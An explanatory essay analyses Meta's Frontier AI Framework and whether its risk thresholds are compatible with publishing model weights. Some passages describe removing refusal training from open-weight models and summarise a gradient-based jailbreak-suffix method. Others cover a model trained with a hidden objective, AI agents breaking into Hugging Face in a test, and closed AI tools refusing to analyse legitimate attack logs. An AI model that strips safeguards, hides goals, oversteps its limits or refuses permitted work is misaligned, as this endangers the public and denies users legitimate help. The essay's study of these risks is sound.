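# Meta's case that its Frontier AI Framework is compatible with releasing model weights

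## What is Meta's framework, and what is an open-weight release?

Meta's Frontier AI Framework is a policy that explains how the company tests its most advanced AI models for catastrophic risks and when it will hold a model back. Meta published it on 3 February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, including the Llama family of language models, launched in 2023. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

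Adopting a safety framework and publishing model weights seem to conflict. A safety framework is a promise to keep control of a model that turns out to be dangerous, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Yet in the first version of its framework, Meta (2025) wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with the processes the document lays out. Whether the company can do both depends on what a release gives away and what the framework promises.

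### What a recipient of the weights can do

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until the function produces useful output. The finished numbers are stored in files, which a fairly short program loads and runs. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Muse Spark Open, which came out in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can hold the model, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Serving it to many users at once takes much more equipment and skill.

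In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights. Users reach the model through the developer's app or programming interface (API), and every request passes through machines the developer runs. The developer can therefore filter and log requests, ban accounts, or quickly replace the model with a safer one.

With an open-weight release, people can download the model, inspect it and modify it. Modification matters most for safety. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, since refusal is also a behavior that the developer trained in. Filters that check a model's output are separate programs, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out.

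People routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece from September 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face carried thousands of these "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced models. Hundreds of them derived from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had delayed that July for extra safety testing. The three don't oppose openness, and they argue that better safeguards and common standards could make such releases safer. Their count shows that removing the safeguards is easy and that many people do it, but not how many people use the modified models to do harm.

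A release is also effectively permanent. Meta can delete the files from its site, and a host can take down its copy, but neither can delete the copies other people have downloaded. Özcan and her co-authors note that copies spread quickly.

Patching also fails, because if Meta publishes a corrected model, the users it is meant to stop can keep running the old one. Most users want a software company to fix a security hole because it endangers them, but a safeguard against misuse protects other people from the user.

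Third, Meta loses the ability to monitor how the model is used, because prompts that people type into a model on their own machines never reach the company. When people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, the host can still monitor its own traffic. Mint lists several hosts that offer Muse Spark Open, including Groq and Together AI. But Meta cannot monitor that traffic, and a user who dislikes a host's rules can switch to another or run the model at home.

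Meta does not deny any of this. Its 2025 framework lists "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" among subjects that need more research. Mint reports that when Meta released Muse Spark Open, the company said it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and deploy them on their own.

### Open weights and open source

Meta usually calls these releases "open source", a term from software. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A competent programmer can read the code, see why the program behaves as it does, and rebuild it from scratch.

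A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they reveal little about the data and methods used. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe open-weight models as "not fully open-source". In October 2024, The Decoder's *Spirit LM* mentioned recent criticism of Meta for trying to redefine "open source" to suit itself.

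TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. The licence sets what users may lawfully do with the model's files, but it does not give them the training data. It also does little for safety, because someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to obey its terms.

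### The ways Meta can deploy a model

An open-weight release is one of several deployment options that Meta defines. Its 2025 framework listed three: closed deployment, meaning use inside the company or in Meta's products; limited release, meaning access for a few trusted outside partners; and full release, meaning making the model available outside the company for open research and development. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists five.

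| Type (2026) | Who gets the model | Nearest type in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Meta's own staff | Closed deployment |
| Limited deployment | A limited set of vetted outside parties | Limited release |
| Controlled deployment | A small, capped percentage of product users, before general availability | Closed deployment |
| Closed release | Users of Meta's products at large, without the weights | Closed deployment |
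| Open release | Outside researchers and developers, with the weights | Full release |

Meta can end an internal deployment, a controlled deployment or a closed release whenever it likes, but not an open release. It is unclear whether Meta can end a limited deployment, because it does not specify in its definition whether the vetted parties receive the files or only access to a model that Meta hosts.

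The list matters because Meta judges risk for a particular planned deployment. The same model might be acceptable in an app with filters and account bans but unacceptable as a download. For an open release, Meta says it also considers adversaries who can retrain the model, which it need not do for a model available only through an ordinary API.

A model can also move along the list, but only toward a more open release. In the 2026 version, Meta promises to update its published risk report promptly if, for example, a closed model becomes an open release.

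### Why Meta wrote a framework

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches set limits. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared several of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under these policies, developers test whether a model is approaching a capability that could enable severe harm. If it is, they protect the weights more strongly against theft and add safeguards to the deployed product. They also state conditions under which they would halt development or deployment.

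Meta appears to differ from other developers on protecting model weights. A developer that guards its weights against theft assumes they would be dangerous if the wrong people had them, and an open release lets anyone download them.

Meta wrote its framework because it had promised to. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had accepted a set of voluntary commitments. The two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) asked each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In it the company had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached them. If no mitigation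 could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

That text does not forbid publishing weights. The signatories promised robust security for "unreleased model weights", which leaves a developer free to release them. Signatories could also define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context, or other relevant factors. Mistral AI, a French developer that also releases open-weight models, needed the same latitude as Meta and signed as well.

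One commitment is poorly suited to open release. Signatories undertook to keep monitoring whether their mitigations were adequate and to find further ones "as needed" to keep risks below the thresholds. This is sensible for a hosted model, but after releasing weights, Meta could discover that a safeguard had failed and be unable to add a better one to the copies on other people's machines. An open-weight developer therefore has to get the assessment right before release, with enough margin to cover whatever people learn to do with the model afterwards. The commitments do not specify how large that margin should be.

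### How the framework works

Meta's framework starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes that the company named in 2025, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta defines catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms. One example is the fully automated compromise of a corporate network with up-to-date defences. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways someone might use a model to cause it, and gives examples of the capabilities each scenario would require.

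Staff then test a model for those capabilities during development, comparing it with a "reference class" of similar models from Meta and elsewhere. They choose mitigations based on the results and how the company plans to release the model, and assess the remaining risk. A leadership team approves the release, asks for more testing, or requires more mitigation. Based on the tests, a model falls into one of three risk levels, and the 2025 rules allowed release only at the lowest.

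Meta kept this design in 2026 but added a third field, loss of control over the AI system itself, and made the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for the decisions. A model at either of the upper two levels may now proceed once Meta has shown that its mitigations reduce the risk enough, whereas these levels previously meant an outright stop.

The main events so far:

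- **February 2023:** Meta launches Llama, a family of open-weight language models, as Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, recounts.
- **21 May 2024:** Meta signs the Seoul commitments.
- **3 February 2025:** Meta publishes the Frontier AI Framework.
- **7 April 2026:** Meta publishes version 2 as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.
- **8 April 2026:** Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed release, its first AI model without open weights by the count of The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.
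- **10 August 2026:** Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models that can run on a laptop.
- **15 October 2026:** Meta releases Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of Muse Spark.

Meta argues for open release, but its best model, Muse Wonder, remains closed. Meta launched it shortly before Muse Spark Open, which is less advanced.

### Meta's case, and how much of it Meta has said

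Meta argues that openness improves safety, because outsiders can examine the models and Meta can learn from what they find. It also argues that a release should be stopped only if the model would help bring about a catastrophe, and that rules based on a model's capabilities spread effort over risks that may never plausibly arise.

In *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the announcement that accompanied the 2025 framework, Meta wrote that its open source approach "helps us to better anticipate and mitigate risk" because the wider community independently assesses its models.

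The third is nearly as explicit. Meta wrote in 2025 that starting from outcomes let it concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks from particular capabilities". It had just remarked that some developers define their thresholds by capability, but it did not name any that make this mistake. The 2026 version drops the sentence and makes a much milder claim, that Meta's approach directs effort to the highest-priority risks while still allowing systematic evaluation of "emergent, less substantiated risks".

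The second part is mostly an inference from how the framework is built. Meta ties its thresholds to catastrophic outcomes, says that "in the extreme" they involve restricting development or release, and says that it wants to avoid "unduly hindering innovation" in models that pose no such risk. Together, these come close to a rule that only extreme outcomes stop a release, but Meta does not assert the rule in those words. The rule also may not cover everything that could lead Meta to keep a model closed, because Meta says that the framework covers only part of the risks it assesses and, since 2026, that final deployment decisions may take other factors into account.

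The claim that connects these parts is that a developer can give up control of a model and still keep its promises about catastrophic risk. This claim is also largely a reconstruction. Meta announced in 2025 that it would do both. The document's implied reasoning is that Meta checks a model before release, so a model that passes is safe enough to release. By April 2026, Meta's wording was more guarded. It had dropped the sentence about continuing to release models openly, and it now lists weights among the things it sees a benefit in sharing when that is "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework".

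## When did the 2025 framework say that a release must stop?

Under the 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that gave people significant help toward any of eight threat scenarios in cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons. It would also stop developing a model if one of those scenarios could not happen without it and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta set these rules in response to the Seoul pledge.

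Whether Meta could publish a model's weights therefore depended on which scenarios it had listed, how it tested for them and how much help it counted as significant.

### From a catastrophic outcome to a decision

The framework covered only Meta's most advanced models. Meta described these in the introduction as forthcoming models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, but in the glossary it included only models that exceed them. A model that only matched the most advanced existing ones would therefore need the full process under the introduction, but might not under the glossary.

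For each of six catastrophic outcomes, Meta described one or two threat scenarios and gave examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need for them.

| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenarios | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated compromise, from start to finish, of a company network with best-practice protection | A model runs every stage of the attack, for example to steal trade secrets or demand a ransom, far more cheaply than black-market services or in a short time | Solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional |
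| Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more, again cheaply or quickly | Finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage from long-running frauds and scams | A model runs a whole scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, far more cheaply than black-market services | Carrying out long tasks with the web and other software |
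| Chemical and biological 1: spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Small cells learn enough to succeed at complex workflows; small cells can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols | Graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry |
| Chemical and biological 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production; such a group improves a medium-impact agent to match one | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty |
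| Chemical and biological 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources meaningfully speeds up work on a novel agent | Use of biological design software |

Meta withheld the detailed steps of each scenario while it worked out how to balance transparency against security. Outsiders can see what Meta was trying to prevent, but not how much of an attack a model must carry out before Meta treats the scenario as complete.

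A risk had to meet four criteria to get onto the list. It had to be plausible, meaning that Meta's staff could trace a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario along that path that they could simulate. It had to be catastrophic, as Meta defines the word. It had to be "net new", meaning that the outcome was not possible with existing tools at that scale, for that kind of actor or at that cost. And it had to be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel the damage at once or that it would become inevitable because no feasible remedy existed.

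The criteria are narrower than they sound. "Plausible" partly means "testable", so a danger that many experts expect could still fail that criterion if nobody knows how to simulate it. A harm that builds up over years and could in principle be reversed fails the last criterion, however large it is. Meta conceded in the 2026 version that some catastrophic harms do not meet all four criteria, and said it deals with them through other safety processes.

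During training, staff ran what Meta called an "absence validation test" on an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, to see whether it lacked the enabling capabilities. If it did, training continued and staff kept monitoring the capabilities. If the model had all the capabilities a scenario needed, and was good enough at them, staff then tested whether it would enable someone to carry out the scenario. They might also run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it with existing resources.

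The tests were meant to reflect the planned release. Staff were to give the model the tools and supporting software that a particular attacker might use to get more out of it. They could also consider how much the attacker would have to spend and whether he could get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. However, Meta referred to the tools available in the "current ecosystem", and people will keep building better tools for a model long after they have downloaded it.

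Meta set no numerical threshold because, it wrote, current evaluations did not make it possible to define sufficient performance with fixed numbers. Company experts would instead deliberate over the evidence, and senior managers would approve the final judgement on uplift.

### The three risk levels

The results placed a model at one of three levels. This is the core of the 2025 framework, as Meta set it out:

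| Level | Test | Consequence | Access and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift toward any threat scenario | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |
| High | The model gives significant uplift toward a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | Do not release; apply mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team only, with protection against hacking and theft |
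| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |

A model at either of the upper levels stays unreleased, so an open-weight release depends on whether the model is rated moderate or high. That boundary depends on the word "significant", which Meta defined circularly as significantly improving performance on key capabilities or tasks that a catastrophe would require. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, reported in its issue brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that every member's biological threshold used similar wording, referring to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum admitted that this wording leaves developers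 to use their own judgement and makes it hard to compare companies' standards.

The boundary between high and critical depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome, and added that a model is critical if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". The test is demanding because a model could do most of the work in an attack and still not meet it if the attackers had another way to do that work. Meta's announcement described the thresholds more loosely, as based on how far its models "facilitate" the threat scenarios, which a model can do without being essential to them.

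Each scenario describes one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Meta argued that if a model does not uniquely enable that part, the part remains a barrier and nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe. The argument works if attackers have no other way past the barrier. But if both the model and another tool can do the essential part, the model does not uniquely enable it, and the barrier is still gone. The argument also requires every route to the catastrophe to include that part, and Meta did not explain how it would establish this.

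#### The proposed deployment context

Under the framework, a model was critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The same model might be critical if released for download but not if offered through an app with filters, so Meta could change a model's risk level by changing its release plan.

In *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a LessWrong post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought this made it easy never to reach "stop development". Meta could narrow the proposed deployment, or point out that very aggressive mitigations would make the model safe, even if they made it much less useful. He compared this with a similar loophole in OpenAI's policy. The framework's text supports his reading, but the loophole does little for someone who wants to publish weights. It works by moving the model to a more restricted deployment, so it weakens the promise to stop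 development.

The framework barred Meta from publishing the weights of a high-risk model, but it is less clear whether Meta could use such a model in its own products. The glossary counts deployment in Meta's products as a form of release, and the table restricts a high-risk model to a core research team, so "do not release" seems to rule out putting the model in WhatsApp. But elsewhere Meta promised only that it would not release such a model "externally", and said that staff would test how well the mitigations held up on models that were not being considered for external release. Stein-Perlman took this to mean that, in practice, Meta would keep the weights of a dangerous model private and make any hosted version reasonably resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals.

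#### After a critical result

If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development, investigate, and try to bring the risk down to moderate. It would also look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe, since carrying out one essential part of an attack does not complete it. If Meta found more barriers, it would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and test the model again, and the model's risk level could then drop to high. If it found none, development would stay on hold until Meta had adequate mitigations.

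So if Meta assessed a model as critical, it could respond by adding to the list of things a model must do to count as critical. This is partly reasonable, because a scenario that turns out to be far from sufficient for a catastrophe was a poor basis for the threshold. But it is awkward to change the threshold after a particular model has met it. Meta would then rate that model as high, which would allow it to resume developing the model but not to release it.

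### One model, worked through the table

Suppose that Meta trains a new model and plans to publish the weights. Early tests find all the enabling capabilities for the scenario in which small cells of low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta commissions an uplift study using a harmless procedure of similar difficulty, with ten stages. (The study and its numbers are invented. Meta has given no figures for where its lines fall.)

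Volunteers with little laboratory training attempt the procedure, but none of them finishes it. The control group, using textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, gets through three stages on average, while the group with the new model gets through seven.

The model is high risk, so Meta cannot release it under the framework. The risk is above moderate because going from three stages to seven is significant uplift in any ordinary sense, and below critical because the volunteers still cannot complete the procedure.

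Meta could then try to lower the risk by training the model to refuse questions about the procedure, and run the study again. But Meta had promised to check that the risk would stay within the thresholds once it released the model as planned, and the plan is to publish the weights. A fair test would therefore have to include volunteers using a copy with the refusals stripped out. If they still reach the seventh stage, the model is still high risk. If Meta decides to offer the model only through an app, with filters that the volunteers cannot remove, they may do no better than the control group, which would make the model moderate risk for that deployment.

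The result would be critical only if the group with the model consistently completed all ten stages, the control group could not, and Meta found no mitigation that worked for an open release. If both groups finished, the model would not be uniquely enabling and might not even show significant uplift, so the result depends heavily on what the control group is given.

The 2025 framework does not settle whether Meta may publish a model that has a smaller effect, so Meta's managers decide. An example would be a test in which the volunteers with the model reach the fourth stage and the control group reaches the third.

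### Why Meta starts from outcomes

Meta did not set its limits by capability. A capability threshold might require certain protections for a model with PhD-level skill in virology, whether or not anyone has worked out a complete route from that skill to an attack. Meta objected that this ascribes too much risk to a capability alone, since people can use advanced abilities for good or ill.

The ability that the framework's table lists for large-scale scams is carrying out long tasks that require planning and the use of software, which a useful AI assistant also does. Graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry would help a small cell of attackers, but it also helps many students. A limit set at either ability would block nearly every good model. Meta instead asked whether a model would enable someone to carry out the whole scenario, hoping to stop the dangerous models without "unduly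 hindering" the rest.

Meta also argued that thresholds tied to outcomes should need less rewriting than those tied to capabilities, because capabilities change as the technology develops while the disasters people want to prevent stay much the same. The record so far is mixed. Fourteen months later, Meta had redrafted all three cyber outcomes and added a new field, but had left the chemical and biological outcomes nearly unchanged.

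The third argument concerns effort wasted on "theoretical risks", which Meta thought "may not plausibly be presented by the technology we are actually building". Meta didn't say whom it was criticizing, but the remark could apply to any developer, regulator or campaigner who would restrict a model for having some ability, such as doing AI research on its own, before anyone had shown how that ability leads to a particular catastrophe. That could include much of the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common kind of threshold in its members' biological safety rules.

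But the Forum's comparison makes the disagreement look smaller. It defines a capability threshold in terms of abilities "relevant to a threat scenario", so developers who use one have also thought about how the harm would happen. The Forum also compared six members' biological thresholds, including Meta's, and found that they all test, with slight variations, whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Meta calls its version an outcome and most others call theirs a capability, but staff at either kind of company would run much the same study. The Forum speaks for the companies whose policies it compared, so it has some reason to stress what they agree on, but the thresholds quoted in its appendix are alike.

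The Frontier Model Forum also described a drawback of Meta's approach. Outcome-based thresholds connect a model directly to real harm, but realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to write and test for, while capabilities are easier to measure. A developer using outcome thresholds might release a harmful model because nobody had written down the way it does harm, whereas one using capability thresholds might restrict a harmless model.

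Collman, Rogero and Brewer made this point against the whole industry in 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long warned of extinction from AI. After reviewing the policies of five developers, including Meta, they argued that a developer should estimate the total risk, including the risk from things it has failed to think of, and decide in advance how much it will accept. Listing the foreseeable risks and guarding against each one is not enough, they said, because the list will be incomplete. They compared the AI companies unfavourably with the oil industry and NASA, and found that none of the five frameworks provided for estimating any probabilities.

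Capability thresholds are also lists, so this objection doesn't favor them. Meta partly answered it by promising to hold periodic workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios. Collman and colleagues would reply that a developer needs protection against a danger before anyone has identified it. That reply is especially strong for published weights, because adding a danger to the list does nothing about the copies people have already downloaded.

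### The first objections

Critics responded within days, and several began with praise. Aidan O'Gara, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, called the framework a meaningfully stronger commitment than he had expected from Meta, then asked whether the high and critical levels differ at all.

His argument starts from the "net new" criterion. An outcome is net new if it cannot currently be achieved at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. Attackers can already make biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks in the United States showed, so a model only saves them money or time. But any saving makes the attack possible within some budget that was previously too small, and the model uniquely enables the attack at that budget. Uplift toward an already achievable attack would then always be critical rather than high.

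One reply to O'Gara, based on the text, is that Meta fixes its scenarios in advance, so a tester is not free to pick whatever budget makes the model look essential. In the laboratory scenario, small cells of low or moderate skill must carry out the protocols consistently. A model can take them from three stages to seven without getting them to the end, which is a coherent description of the high level. The reply is weaker for the cyber scenarios. All three describe an attack that costs "significantly less" than black-market services, though in the first two speed can substitute for lower cost. Meta named no price or time, so nobody can tell from the text how cheap or quick an attack must become before the model moves from high to critical. O'Gara's doubt about the two levels therefore stands for these scenarios. It matters little for publishing weights, because the framework does not allow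 Meta to release a model at either level.

Stein-Perlman rightly thought the bar for the cyber outcomes was very high. The network in the first outcome is fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Many hospitals and local governments fall short of that, and a model that could break into all of them might do enormous damage without meeting Meta's description. Meta could answer that criminals already break into badly protected networks, so the outcome would not be net new. But that would overlook scale, which is part of Meta's own criterion. Meta has since changed the scenario to cover networks with security typical of their kind.

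He was also unimpressed by the mitigations, "insofar as they're detailed". Meta gave four examples: fine-tuning; filtering for misuse, with procedures for responding to it; screening users against sanctions lists and blocking certain locations; and releasing in stages so that others can prepare. People who run a downloaded model themselves can leave out the filtering and blocking. Meta did not indicate which mitigations it would rely on for downloadable models, although it had just said it intended to continue releasing them.

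The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) three days after the framework came out. It welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objected that Meta considered only misuse. It found this strange in a year when experts expected AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, to be a major trend. The criticism was accurate, because in all eight scenarios a person or group uses the model to do harm, or a model automates a crime on someone's behalf. Meta did mention that a model's capacity for deception could make test results unreliable, and said that automated AI research might increase a model's abilities. But it treated both as complications in testing for misuse, and added loss of control as a separate danger only in 2026.

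The Center for AI Policy also criticized the requirement that a model possess "all" of a scenario's enabling capabilities, arguing that a model that helps with a single important step would escape some of the mitigations. This is partly a misreading, because Meta used the requirement to decide when to test whether a model could enable a complete scenario. A model that significantly improves performance on key tasks can be rated high without having every listed capability, but only if someone notices the improvement. Meta wrote that uplift studies help it tell high from moderate, and that it "may" run them where earlier results suggest a closer look is needed. A model that lacks one listed capability could therefore be rated moderate, and need nothing further on catastrophic risk before an open-weight release, without anyone having measured how much it helps with the others.

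The Center also complained, more broadly, that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its promises, and that a company tempted by profit and prestige should not judge its own products. The critics' complaints about wording are part of the same problem, because without a number for "significant" or published steps for the scenarios, an outsider would find it hard to show that Meta had broken its own rule.

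### What the benefits of a model could change

Meta wrote that it would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical threshold. It argued that the reason to build advanced AI is the good it can do, and that a company that looks only at the dangers may choose safeguards that destroy the model's value.

Benefits did not count at the critical level. At the moderate level, they could support a release that the table already allowed. The high level is less clear, because benefits count below the critical threshold, but Meta also said it would not release high-risk models. These statements can both hold if benefits influence *how* Meta reduces the risk. Meta would then choose, between two equally effective mitigations, the one that leaves the model more useful. Meta did not write that a large enough benefit could justify releasing a high-risk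 model, and the table does not allow it.

Benefits might still influence the managers' earlier decision about whether uplift is significant. The framework does not require them to judge uplift separately from benefits, and they would want to rate a very promising model as moderate risk. Meta acknowledged that weighing benefits against risks is subjective, and it offered no formula. It gave the example of scientific research, which clearly benefits from AI but whose value is extremely hard to quantify.

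Meta wrote in its announcement that open source AI gives people free access to powerful and often expensive technology, encourages competition, and is essential to America's lead in innovation, economic growth and national security. Some of these benefits depend on publishing the weights, but a closed model can also provide others, such as help with scientific research. Under the framework, Meta considers the benefits of the technology it develops, but not how much of that benefit would be lost if it kept the weights private. Its comparisons are much stricter for risk, where it measures uplift against what people can already do with existing resources and leaves out any outcome that is not net new. Because it set no such baseline for benefits, Meta could count everything the model is good for in favor of an open release, and count against it only the harm that people could not already do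 with existing tools.

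## Why does Meta say that openness makes AI safer?

Meta claims that openness reduces the danger of AI, in addition to providing cheap access and more competition. Those other benefits are reasons to release a model, but they do not make it less dangerous. Over about two years, the company and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, have given three different arguments for the safety claim.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter with the Llama 3.1 models, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. Meta argued in 2025 that when anyone can examine a model, people find problems its developer missed. By August 2026 Zuckerberg was most worried about concentration of control. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argued against leaving "superintelligence",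 meaning AI far beyond human ability, in the hands of a few companies or governments, or of an AI system itself.

These arguments rest on different facts. Scrutiny might improve models that nobody could have used in an attack, and concentration of power could be a grave danger even if open release also helped terrorists.

### Outside scrutiny

In the 2025 framework, Meta expected independent assessments by the wider community to make its models safer and more trustworthy, and to improve methods of evaluating risk across the field. In the 2026 version, Meta kept only the claim about better methods, which is easier to defend but doesn't address whether a particular release is safe.

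For scrutiny to make Meta's models safer, outsiders have to be able to learn something from the weights that they could not learn through an API. They also have to examine the weights and report what they find, and Meta has to be able to act on those reports. The same access must not help attackers more than it helps researchers.

There is good evidence that people can learn more about a model when they have its weights. Someone using an API sees only the text that comes back, while someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the output, read the activity inside the model, and retrain it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) depended on this access in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They wanted a string of characters that would make a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the prompt. Their program used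 the weights to estimate which substitutions in the string would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, tried the promising ones, kept the best and repeated the process. They ran this on Vicuna, a chat model that academics had built from Llama. The strings also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

So research on open weights exposed a weakness in closed models, and their developers could start working on it. The paper is also a set of instructions for attacking those models.

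#### Would vetted access do as well?

Under vetted access, a developer lets selected researchers work with a model's weights or internals on agreed terms. That would have been enough for the experiment on Vicuna, which needed one research group and a fairly small model. Vicuna was itself built on the first version of Llama, which Meta had offered only to researchers who applied. Someone posted the files online within about two weeks of Llama's announcement. Vetting researchers and then sending them the files is therefore a weak form of control, and having them run their experiments on the developer's own machines is a stronger one.

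A later experiment is closer to a direct test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams could study the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only prompt the model, without access to its training data, and did not find the aim. This deeper access mattered a great deal, but Anthropic provided it without publishing the weights. Open-weight releases also usually leave out the training data that the successful teams had.

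Vetted access gives researchers less independence than public weights do, because the developer decides who may examine the model and can turn away critics, set terms for publication or end the arrangement. With public weights, people Meta would never have invited can check its published results. Research is also easier to repeat, because a downloaded copy stays the same, while a developer may alter or retire a hosted model. The scrutiny argument is therefore strongest as an argument about holding Meta to account.

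#### Finding a fault and fixing it

Zuckerberg compares models with open source software, which he says has proven more secure because many people can find flaws, harden the system and upgrade easily. But even for software, publishing the code allows inspection without guaranteeing it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a free encryption library that much of the web relied on, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Weights are far harder to read than code. Upgrading also doesn't stop people from misusing copies they already have.

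Another problem is that the wider community can assess a model only after Meta has decided to release it, so its findings can improve only Meta's later release decisions. This works well if abilities grow in small steps, because people can notice a worrying one while it is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, but badly if a dangerous ability first appears in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. To judge a model before release, Meta depends on its own staff and on outside experts whom it brings in through vetted access "where appropriate".

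### The balance of power

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg distinguished between unintentional and intentional harm. He thought scrutiny of open models would address the unintentional kind. For intentional harm, he argued that institutions with more computing power could check individuals and small groups, much as Meta uses large AI systems to catch people who abuse its social networks with smaller systems. He thought powerful states such as China would steal closed models anyway, so keeping weights private would mostly deprive universities, start-ups and small businesses of access.

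Zuckerberg repeated the argument about small groups in 2026. He wrote that police and armies have more weapons and intelligence than criminals do, and that with AI they will also have more computing power to get more out of the same models. He also argued that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems and the world would be more secure than it is now.

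The comparison with social networks is weaker than it looks because Meta can observe much of what happens on its own networks and delete accounts, but it cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded. This also weakens Zuckerberg's proposal that AI companies help the police identify people who misuse their systems. The consequences of failure also differ, since a social network is doing well if it blocks 99 percent of scams, but stopping 99 out of 100 attempts to start a pandemic is not enough because one still succeeds.

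Zuckerberg has also changed which side he wants the balance to favour. In 2024 he wanted larger institutions to check smaller actors. In 2026 he called for a balance "that favors individuals", and also wrote that the defenders who restrain bad actors must always have more power and resources. The two 2026 positions are compatible if most individuals are on the defenders' side. But a company that publishes weights cannot choose which individuals gain power from them, so the argument depends on how well defenders can use the weights.

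#### Software

Meta's argument is strongest in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, so the same model helps both. Once someone has written a patch, others can copy it with almost no effort.

Supporters of open weights gained a concrete example in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial tools, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, but the tools treated the attack logs as potentially malicious. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Zuckerberg cites the incident as an example of a company using open models to patch vulnerabilities, but the newspaper describes only the analysis of logs.

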